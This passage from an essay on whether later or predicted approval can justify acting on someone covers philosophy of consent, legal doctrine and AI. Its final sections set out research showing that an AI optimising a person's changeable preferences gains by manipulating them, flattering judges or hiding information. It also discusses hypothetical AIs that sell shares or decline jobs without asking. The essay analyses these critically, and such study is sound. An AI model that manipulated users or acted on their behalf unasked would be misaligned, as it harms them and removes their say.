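Another objection is that whoever acts on someone might also cause that person's later approval. Chwang imagines a mad scientist who interferes with passers-by and then brainwashes them into consenting. He also considers cults that impose harsh rules on children while teaching them beliefs that will make them accept those rules. Ordinary parents do something similar when they restrict their children and teach them the values by which the children will later judge the restrictions.

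If brainwashing has changed someone's mind, Chwang would give more weight to her earlier opinion. But a child who grows up in a cult may never have had one, so in such cases he looks at how the approval came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas a walker who hears about the unsafe bridge can think it over and still complain. Chwang doesn't say exactly which influences are acceptable, and he points out that a scientist could just as easily brainwash people into consenting beforehand.

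Consent given after an act has a weakness that prior consent lacks, because the act itself may have influenced the answer. If a patient agrees to an operation only after it is done, the operation may have changed her mood, her beliefs or what she has left to lose. This matters most when the one who acted can also influence the person who answers, as a capable AI system might.

Chwang spends less time on the effects of memory. Adults may remember their schooldays as better than they were, or treat a child's suffering as unimportant even when they were that child. He answers that people are just as capable of wishful thinking about the future, and he sees no reason to think the distortion is worse in one direction. But Mahon and colleagues' finding about good recoveries suggests that hindsight has its own bias, since patients who consent beforehand can't be swayed by an outcome that nobody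 knows yet.

### When the person refuses at the time

The most disturbing objection concerns a man Chwang calls Don Juan. Women refuse him, but he has sex with them anyway because he has good reason to think they will accept it afterward. This is rape, whatever they say later, yet if later consent could make an earlier act permissible, it might seem to excuse him.

Chwang offers two answers. First, he suspects that people imagine the women as grateful afterward, and gratitude isn't consent. If the women neither welcomed nor minded the encounter, he says, then "arguably Don Juan was permitted after all". Few readers will accept that about a woman who was saying no at the time. In his second, better answer, he assumes that Don Juan acts wrongly and says that sex needs special rules. If a woman agrees to sex on Monday and refuses on Tuesday, a man who goes ahead on Tuesday rapes her. Nobody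 concludes from this that prior consent is worthless. Her refusal at the time outweighs any consent she gives earlier or later.

But the same rule seems to apply well beyond sex. *Fickle consent* (Dougherty, 2013) describes Alfred, who has asked a friend to pierce his ear. Alfred always loses his nerve just beforehand and regains it afterward, so when he cancels, the friend knows that he will later say the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear. In a lower-stakes example, Bethany withdraws her permission for a neighbour to cross her lawn because she wrongly believes that he took her garden gnome. He can prove that someone else did, so he knows she will change her mind, but he still has to take the longer route.

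Dougherty says that if later consent is possible, which he doesn't assume, a refusal at the time outweighs it, as long as the person is in a fit state to refuse. Odysseus, driven mad by the Sirens' song, is not in such a state. Dougherty explains this by the benefits of having such a rule. People have an interest in being able to change their minds, and in others not making mistakes about whether they consent. Someone who respects a refusal is much less likely to make such a mistake than someone who ignores it because he expects consent later.

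Even if Chwang is right, later consent can't justify overriding a capable person's refusal. At most, it could help justify acting on someone who couldn't answer or wasn't asked.

### Does dropping a complaint show that there was no wrong?

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, tests Chwang's view with a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose. The surgeon offers to do some cosmetic work during the operation, and the patient clearly says no. The surgeon is very good at predicting who will like the results, so he does it anyway. The patient loves his new nose, says he would have agreed if he had known how it would look, and does not intend to sue. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him.

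Chwang could reply that the patient's delight might be only gratitude, or that his refusal might outweigh whatever he says later. Sun rules out the first reply by changing the story so that the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and his anger fades over several years until he no longer minds. This patient isn't grateful, but he has exactly the attitude that Chwang describes. Sun argues that Chwang's view therefore implies that the surgeon did nothing wrong. That is very hard to believe, because the patient was right to be angry in the first year, and the fading of his anger didn't make the surgeon's conduct any better.

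The second reply is stronger, because the patient had refused. To remove the refusal as well, suppose the surgeon never mentioned the cosmetic work, although he had plenty of time to do so. The patient notices the change, thinks about it and decides that he doesn't mind. With no refusal to outweigh it, his later consent should make the act permissible if later consent ever does. But the surgeon still made a decision about another man's face without asking him. He was lucky that the patient didn't mind, and that luck doesn't justify what he did.

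An unpaid debt is similar. If a man owes his sister £50 and she tells him to forget it, he no longer has to pay. But he did owe her the money, or she would have had nothing to forgive. A patient who gives up a claim to compensation seems to be doing the same kind of thing. That settles what the surgeon owes the patient from now on, but the surgeon may still have acted wrongly.

In Chwang's own example, a graduate student asked permission to cite his draft after already citing it. It would be strange to say that Chwang forgave a wrong, because he seems never to have had a complaint to give up. This could suggest that his consent made the citation permissible. But he may have had no complaint because a citation does so little harm and because he would have agreed if the student had asked sooner. Both facts were already true when the student cited the draft, so Chwang's reply told the student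 about them but needn't have changed whether the student had done anything wrong.

Someone who says "I don't mind" may therefore be reporting that there was never much to complain about, or releasing another person from a real complaint. Chwang needs those words to go further and make permissible an act that would otherwise have been wrong. He comes close to the debt comparison when he wonders whether later consent could be called forgiveness. He has the intuition, which he admits is weak, that a man can't forgive his brother's betrayal and also sue him for it. Even if he is right, this shows only that forgiving a wrong involves giving up compensation for it.

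A defender of Chwang could appeal to the person's own authority. If the patient insists that the surgeon did him no wrong, it seems presumptuous for a philosopher to correct him, especially since the point of consent is to let people run their own lives. This argument has some force, since the patient should decide whether to complain, and nobody should sue on his behalf. But people can misjudge how others have treated them. An employee may sincerely say she doesn't mind her manager reading her private letters because she wrongly believes he is entitled to. Her authority over her letters lets her permit him to read them in the future, but she can still be mistaken about whether he wronged her by reading them before.

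Sun limits her argument to serious interventions on people's bodies and allows that consent about property may follow different rules. Later approval might therefore justify small acts, such as borrowing a friend's pen. Even then, the borrowing was probably already permissible when it happened, because the friend is easygoing and the stakes were small.

### Gambling on an answer

Another objection, from medical ethics, is that a doctor who could have asked a patient beforehand is to blame for choosing to operate first and ask later, even if Chwang is right that her later consent can make the operation permissible. The doctor could only guess what she would say, so he took an unreasonable risk of treating her with disrespect.

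A drunk driver who gets home safely hasn't hurt anyone, but he deserves blame for risking other people's safety. Likewise, the doctor deserves blame even if his patient gladly approves afterward. The objection doesn't apply to doctors who treat an unconscious patient, because they have no chance to ask. It does apply to the AI system that sold the shares, or at least to the people who set it up to act that way.

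This objection avoids the puzzle about changing the past, but its strength depends on the size of the risk. A doctor who guesses right 99 times in 100 takes a smaller gamble than one who guesses right half the time, and a system that never guessed wrong would hardly be gambling. But if deciding for someone who could have decided for herself is itself disrespectful, better guesses don't remove the disrespect. Sun's surgeon was an excellent judge of which patients would like their noses, yet that doesn't make his conduct seem much better.

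### How the law lets approval work backward

In law, ratification makes later approval count from an earlier date. If an employee orders a van without authority and his employer approves the order a week later, the contract binds the employer as if the employee had been authorized from the start. This helps to answer Van De Veer, since it shows that a rule can attach consequences to a past act because of a later event, without any cause running backward in time.

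The law can do this partly because it controls the consequences. Courts decide who owns the van and who has to pay for it, and they can decide as if the employee had authority on the day, though nobody claims he did. DeMott says an agent breaches his duty to the person he acts for, called the principal, even when he exceeds his authority by mistake. Full ratification would release the principal's claims against the agent and revive his right to a commission. This is closer to forgiving the breach than to finding that there was none.

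Even that release can go too far if the principal approved the deal only to avoid a bigger loss, so ratification law tends to limit how much her approval weakens her claims against the agent. She can be bound by the contract with the van's seller without necessarily having to excuse the employee who ordered it. Chwang's account doesn't obviously allow for this, because he treats giving up the complaint as the essence of consent.

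An approval that looks sincere can also fail the requirement that the principal know the facts. If a broker sells a client's shares without permission and she approves without knowing that he earned a secret commission on the sale, her approval would probably not bind her. A general promise to accept whatever he does next month would probably not bind her either, since ratification applies to specific acts that have already happened.

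Legal systems differ on when silence can count as ratification. Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984) allows tacit ratification when a person knows about an obligation that someone else took on for her and accepts its benefit. South African law is more protective and, according to DeMott, treats a silent principal as having ratified only if her conduct has no other reasonable interpretation. Both approaches are stricter than treating an unanswered message as approval, because the person must at least know what happened.

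Legal systems also differ on whether people can ratify acts done for them while they lacked legal capacity. English and Scots law require the principal to have had capacity both when the agent acted and when she ratified the act. In the United States, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, she needs capacity only when she ratifies. DeMott thinks the English rule can be unfair to individuals, who may lose a good bargain because they can't ratify it after recovering capacity.

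Ratification also has to be fair to outsiders. Suppose an agent buys grain for a principal without authority. If she can wait before deciding, she has something like a free option, because she can ratify the deal if the price rises and walk away if it falls. Meanwhile, the seller may have turned down other buyers. Ratification law therefore limits her power to bind the seller after the fact.

The doctrine also covers only acts done, or professedly done, on the principal's account, according to a definition quoted in the Ninth Circuit's instruction. An employee who orders a van acts for his employer in dealing with a seller. A surgeon who reshapes a nose acts on the patient rather than dealing with someone else on the patient's behalf, and nothing in the law of agency suggests that the patient's later approval makes the surgery proper.

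A different US rule, on agents who act disloyally, comes closer to what Chwang wants. An agent might, for instance, sell their own property to the principal they are supposed to be advising. According to Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, the principal's "knowing and uncoerced assent" after full disclosure in effect cleanses the disloyal act, provided the agent also acted in good faith and dealt fairly with her. An agent who hid a conflict of interest therefore couldn't rely on her approval.

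### Helping an absent neighbour

European civil law, which descends from Roman law, also has rules for people who look after someone else's affairs without permission. Lawyers call this *negotiorum gestio*, or benevolent intervention. In a typical case, a storm damages a house while the owner is away and a neighbour pays for urgent repairs. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, traces the idea to the duties Romans owed to friends and associates, such as managing an absent man's property or going to court for him.

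The law treats the two people somewhat as if they had made a contract. The neighbour has to act with care, account for what he did and hand over anything he gained. If he manages things badly, he may owe damages. In return, he can claim his expenses, but only if his intervention was justified. To decide that, courts have traditionally asked whether it was useful or reasonable, or whether it matched the owner's wishes and best interests.

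This test doesn't depend on whether the owner approves when she gets home. She may have to pay for a repair that she plainly needed and would have wanted, even if she grumbles about it. Jansen reports that the law has never accepted that an intervener can claim his expenses just because he took reasonable care in judging what the owner needed. So if the neighbour carefully but wrongly concludes that she would want a new roof, he may have to bear the cost himself.

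His duties to her, on the other hand, usually don't depend on good motives or a good justification. According to Jansen, this is because people need even more protection from a selfish intervener than from a well-meaning friend. Some German and French writers proposed applying the rules only to justified interventions, but this would have left people unprotected against unjustified ones. If lawmakers applied the same reasoning to AI systems, a company would have to account for every unrequested intervention but could charge only for justified ones.

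Since the eighteenth century, lawyers have often explained these rules by presumed consent, and modern economists describe them as a hypothetical contract that the two people would have made if they could have reached each other. That explanation limits the rules to preventing harm, because nobody has to put up with interference that is merely useful. The neighbour may mend a leaking roof, but he can't repaint the house just because he expects the owner to like the colour.

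Even this limited permission is controversial. The common law of England and the United States has no such general doctrine and offers similar remedies only in special situations. Austria's civil code starts from the principle that meddling in another person's affairs is unlawful. German law is much more generous and can award interveners payment for their work and compensation for injuries, while French and Scots law don't recognise a claim to payment. French and German judges became more cautious about awarding payment to professionals after earlier generosity led to unacceptable results, in cases involving medical services that patients hadn't wanted and firms that tracked down heirs without being asked and then expected a fee.

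## May one act on a prediction of what the person will say?

Someone who acts before asking doesn't have consent yet. At best he has a prediction of it. He may be predicting what the person will say afterward, once she has lived with the result, or what she would have said if he had asked first.

What a person would say if asked beforehand can differ from how she reacts afterward. If the AI system had asked the woman at two o'clock whether to sell her shares, she might have refused because she was fond of the company, yet been delighted that evening, after the price collapsed, that the system had sold them. Conversely, Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil about a colleague who would gladly lend a book to anyone who asked, but resents people taking it without asking. So the claim that someone will be thankful afterward needs a separate defence from the claim that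 she would have agreed if asked.

### Being glad later

People often decide what to do by imagining how they will feel about it later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to the alternative, not feeling happy.

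The same reasoning can go badly wrong. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can correctly predict that she will love the child and won't wish he had never been born. Hardly anyone would take this as a reason for her to conceive now rather than in her twenties.

The young mother can reasonably, and without confusion, prefer that this child exists, because she loves him. She can do so even if she admits that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. Harman sets aside cases where later gladness is a mistake, as when a drug makes someone pleased with choices that are ruining her.

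At fourteen she doesn't love her son, because he doesn't exist yet. Her preference for having had him becomes reasonable only after the choice, so it can't guide that choice. Harman contrasts this with belief. If a woman knows that tomorrow she will have good evidence that a bridge is unsafe, she should arguably believe it today, because the bridge's condition doesn't depend on when she learns of it. But the preferences that are reasonable for her can change, because people's attachments change.

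People also become attached to who they are. Someone who rather likes his laziness and his habit of challenging authority may join the army reserves and come to value the toughness and respect for authority he learns there. His later approval doesn't show that he was wrong to like those traits before he joined.

The girl will be glad if she waits, too, because she will then love the child she has in her twenties. Harman thinks she can still choose wrongly, even though she will be glad either way, because waiting is so much better. Asking which choice would leave someone more glad doesn't help either. A mother of four who is barely coping might be passionately glad she had a fifth child, but only mildly glad she had been prudent if she didn't, although a fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. A company that chose between two AI products by how strongly users said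 they would miss each one could make the same error.

Harman still thinks that predicted gladness normally gives a person some reason to believe she should act. For example, Harman will be glad that she worked on her paper because working was the better choice, so her gladness is good evidence. But predicted gladness gives no such reason if it would be unreasonable, would rest on misleading evidence, or would come from love for someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Even when it does give a reason, it is only evidence that the act is right, whereas Chwang wanted later approval to make the act permissible.

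Suppose an AI assistant turns down a job abroad on a man's behalf without telling him. Ten years later he is married to someone he met at home, and they have a daughter. When he finds out about the job, he is sincerely glad he never went. He knows all the facts and his preference makes sense, but it comes from loving his wife and daughter, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the assistant chose well.

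### When the choice shapes someone else

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks whether "you'll be glad I did it" can justify what one person does to another. She focuses on parents, who have to decide for their children and often defend their decisions this way. The defence is attractive because it makes parents consider what their child will care about. They can also use it when they can't imagine the child's future experience, because they can ask people who have lived through something similar.

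Her main counterexample is a supposedly true story that the journalist A. J. Liebling told about the Fratellini family of circus clowns. One of the last of them, an old man by then, explained on French television why good young clowns had become so rare. When he was a child, his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. If it were enough to predict that the person will be glad, the father would have been entitled to break his son's legs.

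The political philosopher John Rawls had raised a similar problem with the example of a psychiatrist who gives a patient shock treatment that changes her philosophical beliefs. Afterward, she approves of both the new beliefs and the treatment. The psychiatrist can defend the treatment by saying that she is glad of it, but his only explanation for why she is glad is that he gave her the treatment.

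Howard thinks Rawls rejected this kind of reasoning too quickly. Piano lessons also help to produce the love of music that later makes a child approve of them. If the adult can give her own reasons for valuing music, it doesn't matter much that the lessons led her to those reasons. All our values have causes, including the ones we are right to hold. Howard therefore needs a way to distinguish the pianist's case from the clown's.

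She finds it in the idea of an adaptive preference, one that forms because other options have been taken away. Following the social theorist Jon Elster, she holds that this happens unconsciously, as when a prisoner comes to feel that he never much liked the outdoors. The clown's father breaks his son's legs to narrow the boy's future to clowning. Even if he believes that clowning is the best life there is, he has to admit that he couldn't tell whether his son truly valued that life or was making the best of damaged legs. He therefore can't rely on his son's gladness, though it might be genuine.

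Howard's remedy is to predict the person's attitude under every available option and give no weight to an attitude that may be adaptive. She applies this to the clown and to a case from Harman, in which a hearing mother must decide whether her deaf baby should have cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically. Doctors generally think the implants work best if a child gets them before the age of three, when the child is too young to decide.

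| Choice | Attitude if the parent does this | Attitude if the parent does the opposite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the son's legs | Glad, but perhaps adaptively | Glad, with good reason | Fails |
| Leave his legs alone | Glad, with good reason | Glad, but perhaps adaptively | Passes |
| Choose the implants | Glad, with good reason | Glad, with good reason | Undecided |
| Decline the implants | Glad, with good reason | Glad, with good reason | Undecided |

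The clown would be glad either way, but only one of the two attitudes is reliable, so the father may leave his son's legs alone and can't justify breaking them. The deaf child's predicted attitudes don't settle what his mother should do, so she has to decide on other grounds, such as how each choice would affect his access to language. In simpler cases, a person would be glad of one option and regret the other, both with good reason, and Howard thinks this can justify choosing the first.

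Harman had already considered a rule like that and was wary of it. She reasoned that if love can make someone reasonably glad they made a bad choice, an equally reasonable aversion might make someone regret a good one, though she left open whether such aversions exist.

Whether the implants pass the test also depends on how much deafness limits a life, which is disputed. Howard says the mother can reasonably deny that deafness would significantly reduce her son's options, because many of its hardships come from how society treats deaf people. Harman thinks deafness limits a life in important ways that Deaf culture doesn't outweigh. Someone who agreed with her might suspect that a deaf adult's gladness was adaptive, in which case the implants would pass. Harman doesn't say this, since she considers the deaf adult's preference perfectly reasonable. But anyone who uses the test has to decide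 first, on grounds other than predicted gladness, which lost options matter.

The test also gives a slightly odd reason for condemning the clown's father. Most people would object that he crippled a child, and would still object even if someone proved that the son's contentment was genuine. So passing the test may be a useful requirement but not enough to justify an act.

The test would also be hard for an AI system to apply because it requires predictions about lives that nobody will lead. A company that surveys only the people its system acted on learns what they say after the action, not what they would have said without it. Howard focuses on parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide, but an AI system has no parental authority over an adult who could answer for herself.

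### What she would have said

Hypothetical consent avoids some of these problems because it concerns the person as she was before the act, with the attachments she had then. But it faces a different objection, which Enoch sums up by adapting the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark about contracts: "it is no consent at all". Consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it, so the fact that she would have consented does nothing to permit the act.

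A second objection is that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the reasons behind it. An unconscious patient would presumably agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, or because she has children to raise. The doctors already have those reasons to give her the blood, and they look good enough on their own.

Enoch answers the second objection by saying that the doctors don't need to know her reasons. She might have agreed from fear of death, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all these cases, but wouldn't be if she would have refused, then what matters to the doctors is that she would have agreed. Similarly, a biologist may need to know only that a substance dissolves in water, whichever physical structure makes it dissolve.

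He answers the first objection by asking why actual consent matters. Hypothetical water is useless because people want water to relieve thirst, and only real water does that. If people want consent for more than one purpose, hypothetical consent might serve one of them and not another.

Enoch then compares several patients who need blood. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids a transfusion. Another would refuse only because he is terrified of needles. When both are unconscious, Enoch thinks doctors may treat the frightened man, but he finds treating the Christian Scientist much more troubling and isn't sure it is permissible. Both would have refused, but her refusal is part of who she takes herself to be, while he wishes he weren't so frightened.

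Enoch supposes that the Christian Scientist's religion forbids her to accept blood but doesn't treat having received it as a bad thing, so she wakes up perfectly content. He thinks the transfusion would still be more troubling in her case than in the frightened man's. If he is right, how the two would feel afterward doesn't explain the difference, and someone could accurately predict her contentment without seeing what was wrong with treating her.

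Consent protects what Enoch calls "nonalienation", which means not having to live against one's own deep commitments. Someone who knows a person's commitments can respect them without asking her. Consent also protects sovereignty, which is having the final say, as the father claims to have over the salt in his dinner. Hypothetical consent, meaning what a person would say if asked, does not protect sovereignty.

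An unconscious patient can't exercise that last say, so Enoch thinks sovereignty no longer matters in the same way. The remaining question is whether a transfusion fits her commitments, and for most people it does. This explains why doctors don't need her later answer. They were right to give the transfusion even if she dies that night of another injury, or wakes and never mentions it. Carter's theory had much more trouble with patients who die before they can answer.

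The account is less clear when a person's commitments conflict with what they would say. Enoch imagines a devout Christian Scientist who, if he were awake and facing death, would give in and ask for a blood transfusion. Enoch says he doesn't know what to conclude, except that this man differs both from a believer who would hold firm and from a patient with no objection. Even a perfect prediction of the man's answer would therefore not settle whether a system should follow that answer or his commitments.

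### What the law presumes, and when it stops

The Ontario Court of Appeal considered the case of a similar patient in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). In June 1979 Georgette Malette, aged 57, arrived unconscious and bleeding heavily at a hospital in Kirkland Lake after a head-on collision that had killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in her purse, written in French, saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew what the card said but gave her blood when her condition worsened. Her daughter arrived about three hours later and told him to stop, but he refused.

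Malette recovered and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and conscientiously and might well have saved her life. The judge still ordered Shulman to pay her $20,000 for battery, which in law means touching someone without permission in a harmful or offensive way. The appeal court upheld the award.

Without the card, Shulman would have been within his rights. The Ontario Court of Appeal quoted a textbook's three conditions for treating someone in an emergency without consent:

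- The patient is unconscious or can't decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available.
- Waiting for consent would put her at risk of serious injury or death.
- A reasonable person would consent, and this patient probably would too.

Courts have sometimes described such a patient as having given "implied consent". Sydney Robins, the judge who wrote the decision, thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act. On his view, the patient hasn't consented, but the law sets aside the need for consent on the assumption that she would want help.

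The card ruled out that assumption, because nobody could reasonably believe that a woman carrying it would want a transfusion. Shulman therefore no longer had the privilege. He argued that she might have changed her religion, signed under pressure from her family, or accepted the transfusion if he had been able to warn her that she was dying. The judges replied that he had no evidence for any of this, but that real evidence that the card did not reflect her wishes would have entitled him to treat her as he would any other emergency patient.

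In his last argument, he set a forecast of what Malette might have said in the emergency room against what she had already said in writing. Someone could now support that argument with data, for example by showing that a certain share of Witnesses accept blood when death is close. It isn't obvious that such a figure would count as evidence about Malette. The judges wanted to know whether the card expressed her wishes, and she had written it for exactly the situation in which others might hope she would weaken.

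Not every country gives a known refusal this much force. In a case before the Supreme Court of Denmark (2022), staff gave blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness two or three days after he fell, although they knew he had a card refusing it. He never woke, and died a month later of causes unrelated to the transfusion. According to Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah’s Witnesses and the right to refuse medical treatment* (2024), the judges held that Danish law allows life-saving treatment of an unconscious patient "regardless of any advance directive". In *Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that the transfusion had not violated his rights.

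Seven weeks earlier the same court had ruled the other way in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024). The patient, also a Witness, had refused blood in an advance directive, a power of attorney and a further document she signed in hospital. Doctors in Madrid faxed a judge to ask what to do, and told him that she had verbally refused "all types of treatment". He authorised whatever would save her life, and nobody told her. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation, mainly because the judge had decided on such poor information.

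Its judgment also requires doctors who have reasonable doubts about a refusal to make reasonable efforts to settle them. If they can't, they should save the patient's life. European countries may decide whether advance refusals are binding. Spain had chosen to make them binding, so it had to make its system work. The Danish rule doesn't depend on presumed consent, since it allows treatment even when doctors know that the patient would have refused.

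### Would a perfect prediction make asking unnecessary?

If an AI system could predict people's answers almost without error, in Ontario this would help with only the third condition for emergency treatment, that the patient would probably consent. Even if the woman with the shares had been certain to say yes, the sale wouldn't have been an emergency, because she was awake at her desk and waiting a few minutes for her reply would have put nobody in danger.

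But perhaps the law requires too much here. If people ask only to find out the answer, someone who already knows it gains nothing by asking. A man who brings his wife her usual coffee doesn't wrong her by not asking first. Enoch's account gives this view some support, because a system that knew a person's deep commitments could respect them without asking her. It might even respect them more faithfully than she would if she were clicking through a list of requests late at night.

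A system that fully predicted the colleague with the book would predict both that he would say yes and that he would resent not being asked. So a very accurate system would often have reason to ask. It would need to predict not only each person's answer but also how much that person minds when others decide for them.

Even if the AI correctly predicts that the woman won't mind, she still hasn't decided anything. A man may be certain that his girlfriend would accept a marriage proposal, but they aren't engaged until he asks and she accepts. Enoch similarly argues that a dictator whose policies matched all his subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictator, because his subjects would have no say.

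Unlike a prediction, asking the woman also tells her that a sale is about to happen, so she can check the system's reasoning or sell only half. The question may make her think about something she had never considered, and she may only start to decide once she is asked. A good enough model could perhaps simulate her thinking and arrive at the conditions she would have set, but then the system would have made the decision instead of her.

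How much asking first matters depends on the decision. Enoch suggests that hypothetical consent can make an act less seriously wrong even when it doesn't make it permissible. That seems right for an AI that predicts well. If it moves a meeting and is right that nobody objects, people have almost nothing to complain about. But a competent adult has a great deal to complain about if it arranges an operation for them without asking, even if it correctly predicted that they would agree.

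A system can also use a good prediction to decide what permission to request in advance, so that the person still gives the answer. The woman could tell the system that it may sell any holding worth less than a certain amount but must ask about the rest. This is prior consent to a kind of act, and she can withdraw it. If the system predicts with confidence that she would give this permission, it has little excuse for not asking her for it once.

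No real system will be right every time. One that acted on a million people and predicted 99 percent of their answers correctly would be wrong about 10,000 of them. These errors may fall disproportionately on people with unusual convictions, who have the most to lose when others stop asking what they want. A hospital that assumed every patient wanted a transfusion would nearly always be right, but it would have been wrong about Malette.

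Accurate predictions are most useful when the person cannot be asked. Suppose Malette had carried no card, and a system with access to her messages put the chance that she would refuse blood at 90 percent. Under the Ontario rule, a doctor may go ahead only if he has "no reason to believe" that the patient would decline, and the prediction might be such a reason. But she would not have stated a refusal, and if the system were wrong, withholding blood could kill a woman who wanted to live. The European court's approach to doubt fits this case better. The prediction would be a good reason to telephone her daughter at once and search her purse again, but if her wishes were still unclear, the doctor should give her the blood.

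## What if the AI changes the person who is later asked?

After the transfusion that saved her life, Georgette Malette still held the religious beliefs she had when she signed her card. She judged her doctor's action by those beliefs and took him to court. An AI system that advises people every day may change the beliefs by which they judge its actions. Suppose the system that sold the woman's shares had spent six months telling her that she worries too much about money and that sensible investors let software decide. When it asks her that evening whether she minds, she may sincerely say no, although six months earlier she would have been furious.

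In *Consent across power differentials*, Ramana Kumar asks how you can respect the wishes of someone you have a lot of control over, when any sign of those wishes is "one you can manipulate (even inadvertently)". His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting. Even if she doesn't want to steer the child, she has to put something in front of him, such as paints or a football, and she knows what he will say he wants when he sees it.

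Chwang responded to the case of the scientist who brainwashes people by asking whether the influence had bypassed their reasoning. That test doesn't help much here, because the babysitter only arranges what the child sees, and the child still thinks about it. Good intentions don't help much either. Kumar grants that the familiar cases, such as advertising and colonisation, usually involve someone with an agenda, but he thinks a hard problem remains even when the powerful party acts out of love. The power can come from physical resources, allies, speed, knowledge or skill at prediction, and an AI system could have all of these.

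### A model in which the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this worry into mathematics. Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system takes actions, the world changes, and a fixed rule gives each step a score. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring rule change too. Their model has five parts:

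- S is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states of the person, each written θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the AI takes action a.
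- R(θ; s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

The difficulty is in the fourth part, because the AI's action helps determine θ′, the standard by which the person will judge what happens next. In the example of the shares, s includes what the woman owns, and θ includes how she feels about risk and about software that acts without asking.

Someone still has to decide which θ should judge each step. Over n steps, numbered from 0 to n − 1, three natural choices are:

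- the standard she has at each moment, which gives the total Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- the standard she ends up with, which gives Σ R(θₙ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- the standard she started with, which gives Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The three totals are equal if her standard stays the same. If it changes, because of the AI or for some other reason, choosing by different totals may lead to opposite actions.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

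In the main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original views. Bob scores doing nothing at +10 and being shown the theories at −100 by his original standard. He scores doing nothing at −100 and being shown the theories at +100 by his altered standard.

Over three steps, the totals are:

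| What the system does | Which standard judges it | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any of the three | +10 | +10 | +10 | +30 |
| Influences Bob each time | The one he has at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Influences Bob each time | The one he ends up with | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |
| Influences Bob each time | The one he started with | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |

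If we judge each step by the standard Bob holds at that time, a system that influences him loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. Its total over n steps is 100(n − 2), compared with 10n for doing nothing. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, 20 to 0, but influencing Bob scores higher over three or more.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the change is permanent and the AI's actions have predictable effects. If the altered person can be made to give a higher long-run average score than the unaltered person ever would, an AI that plans far enough ahead will do best by altering her, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate anyone.

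Using only Bob's final standard is worse. The first influence now scores +100, because it changes Bob from someone who objects to it into someone who is delighted with it, and his original objection doesn't lower the score. Influence therefore scores higher than the alternative after a single step, by 100 to 10.

Someone who judges an earlier act by the person's later answer is using this final standard. Carroll and colleagues point out that a common way of training chatbots resembles it. People compare finished replies, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. A chatbot can do well in this training by giving better answers, but also by flattering the people who judge it or hiding information from them.

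A critic could say that the example is rigged. If Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored it at −10,000, and even the first method would have protected him for a long time. But the altered Bob could then raise his own scores without limit to outweigh his former self's. A deeper objection is that if the scores are right, Bob gains more than he loses and there is nothing to complain about. This assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of him, which philosophers and economists dispute. The later Bob can't settle the dispute by reporting how pleased he is, because both sides already agree that he's pleased.

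### Why the original standard isn't a safe choice

Judging everything by what the person wanted before the AI came along protects Bob as long as he starts out with his original views. But if he already believes the conspiracy theories when the system first measures his preferences, it will keep him believing them. Even if he began to doubt them by chance, the system would do best by its own measure by talking him out of his doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Measuring his preferences again every few months might not help, because once he is locked in, he will ask to stay as he is.

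In another of their examples, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his original standard would encourage those patterns, although he might have come to question them without the chatbot.

The original standard can also require the AI to change someone into a person who hates the result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet even if it makes him unhappy. He would never start on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he becomes a poet, he can't stand it, and each further step scores −10 by his new standard. An AI that still followed his original standard would keep him writing.

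Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the standard, and none works everywhere:

| What counts | What the system does to Bob at first | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The standard he has at each moment | Influences him | It pays to make people easier to please |
| His final standard | Influences him | Earlier objections disappear |
| His initial standard | Nothing | It locks people in, and pushes Derek into poetry |
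| The standards he would have had without the AI | Nothing | It also pushes Derek into poetry |
| His standard at each moment, if the AI leaves its development unchanged | Nothing | It rules out helpful influence too |
| Only the next step | Nothing | It serves clickbait that users later resent |
| One standard chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| Every standard he could come to have, all of which must find the AI's conduct at least as good as inaction | Nothing | It often permits nothing at all |

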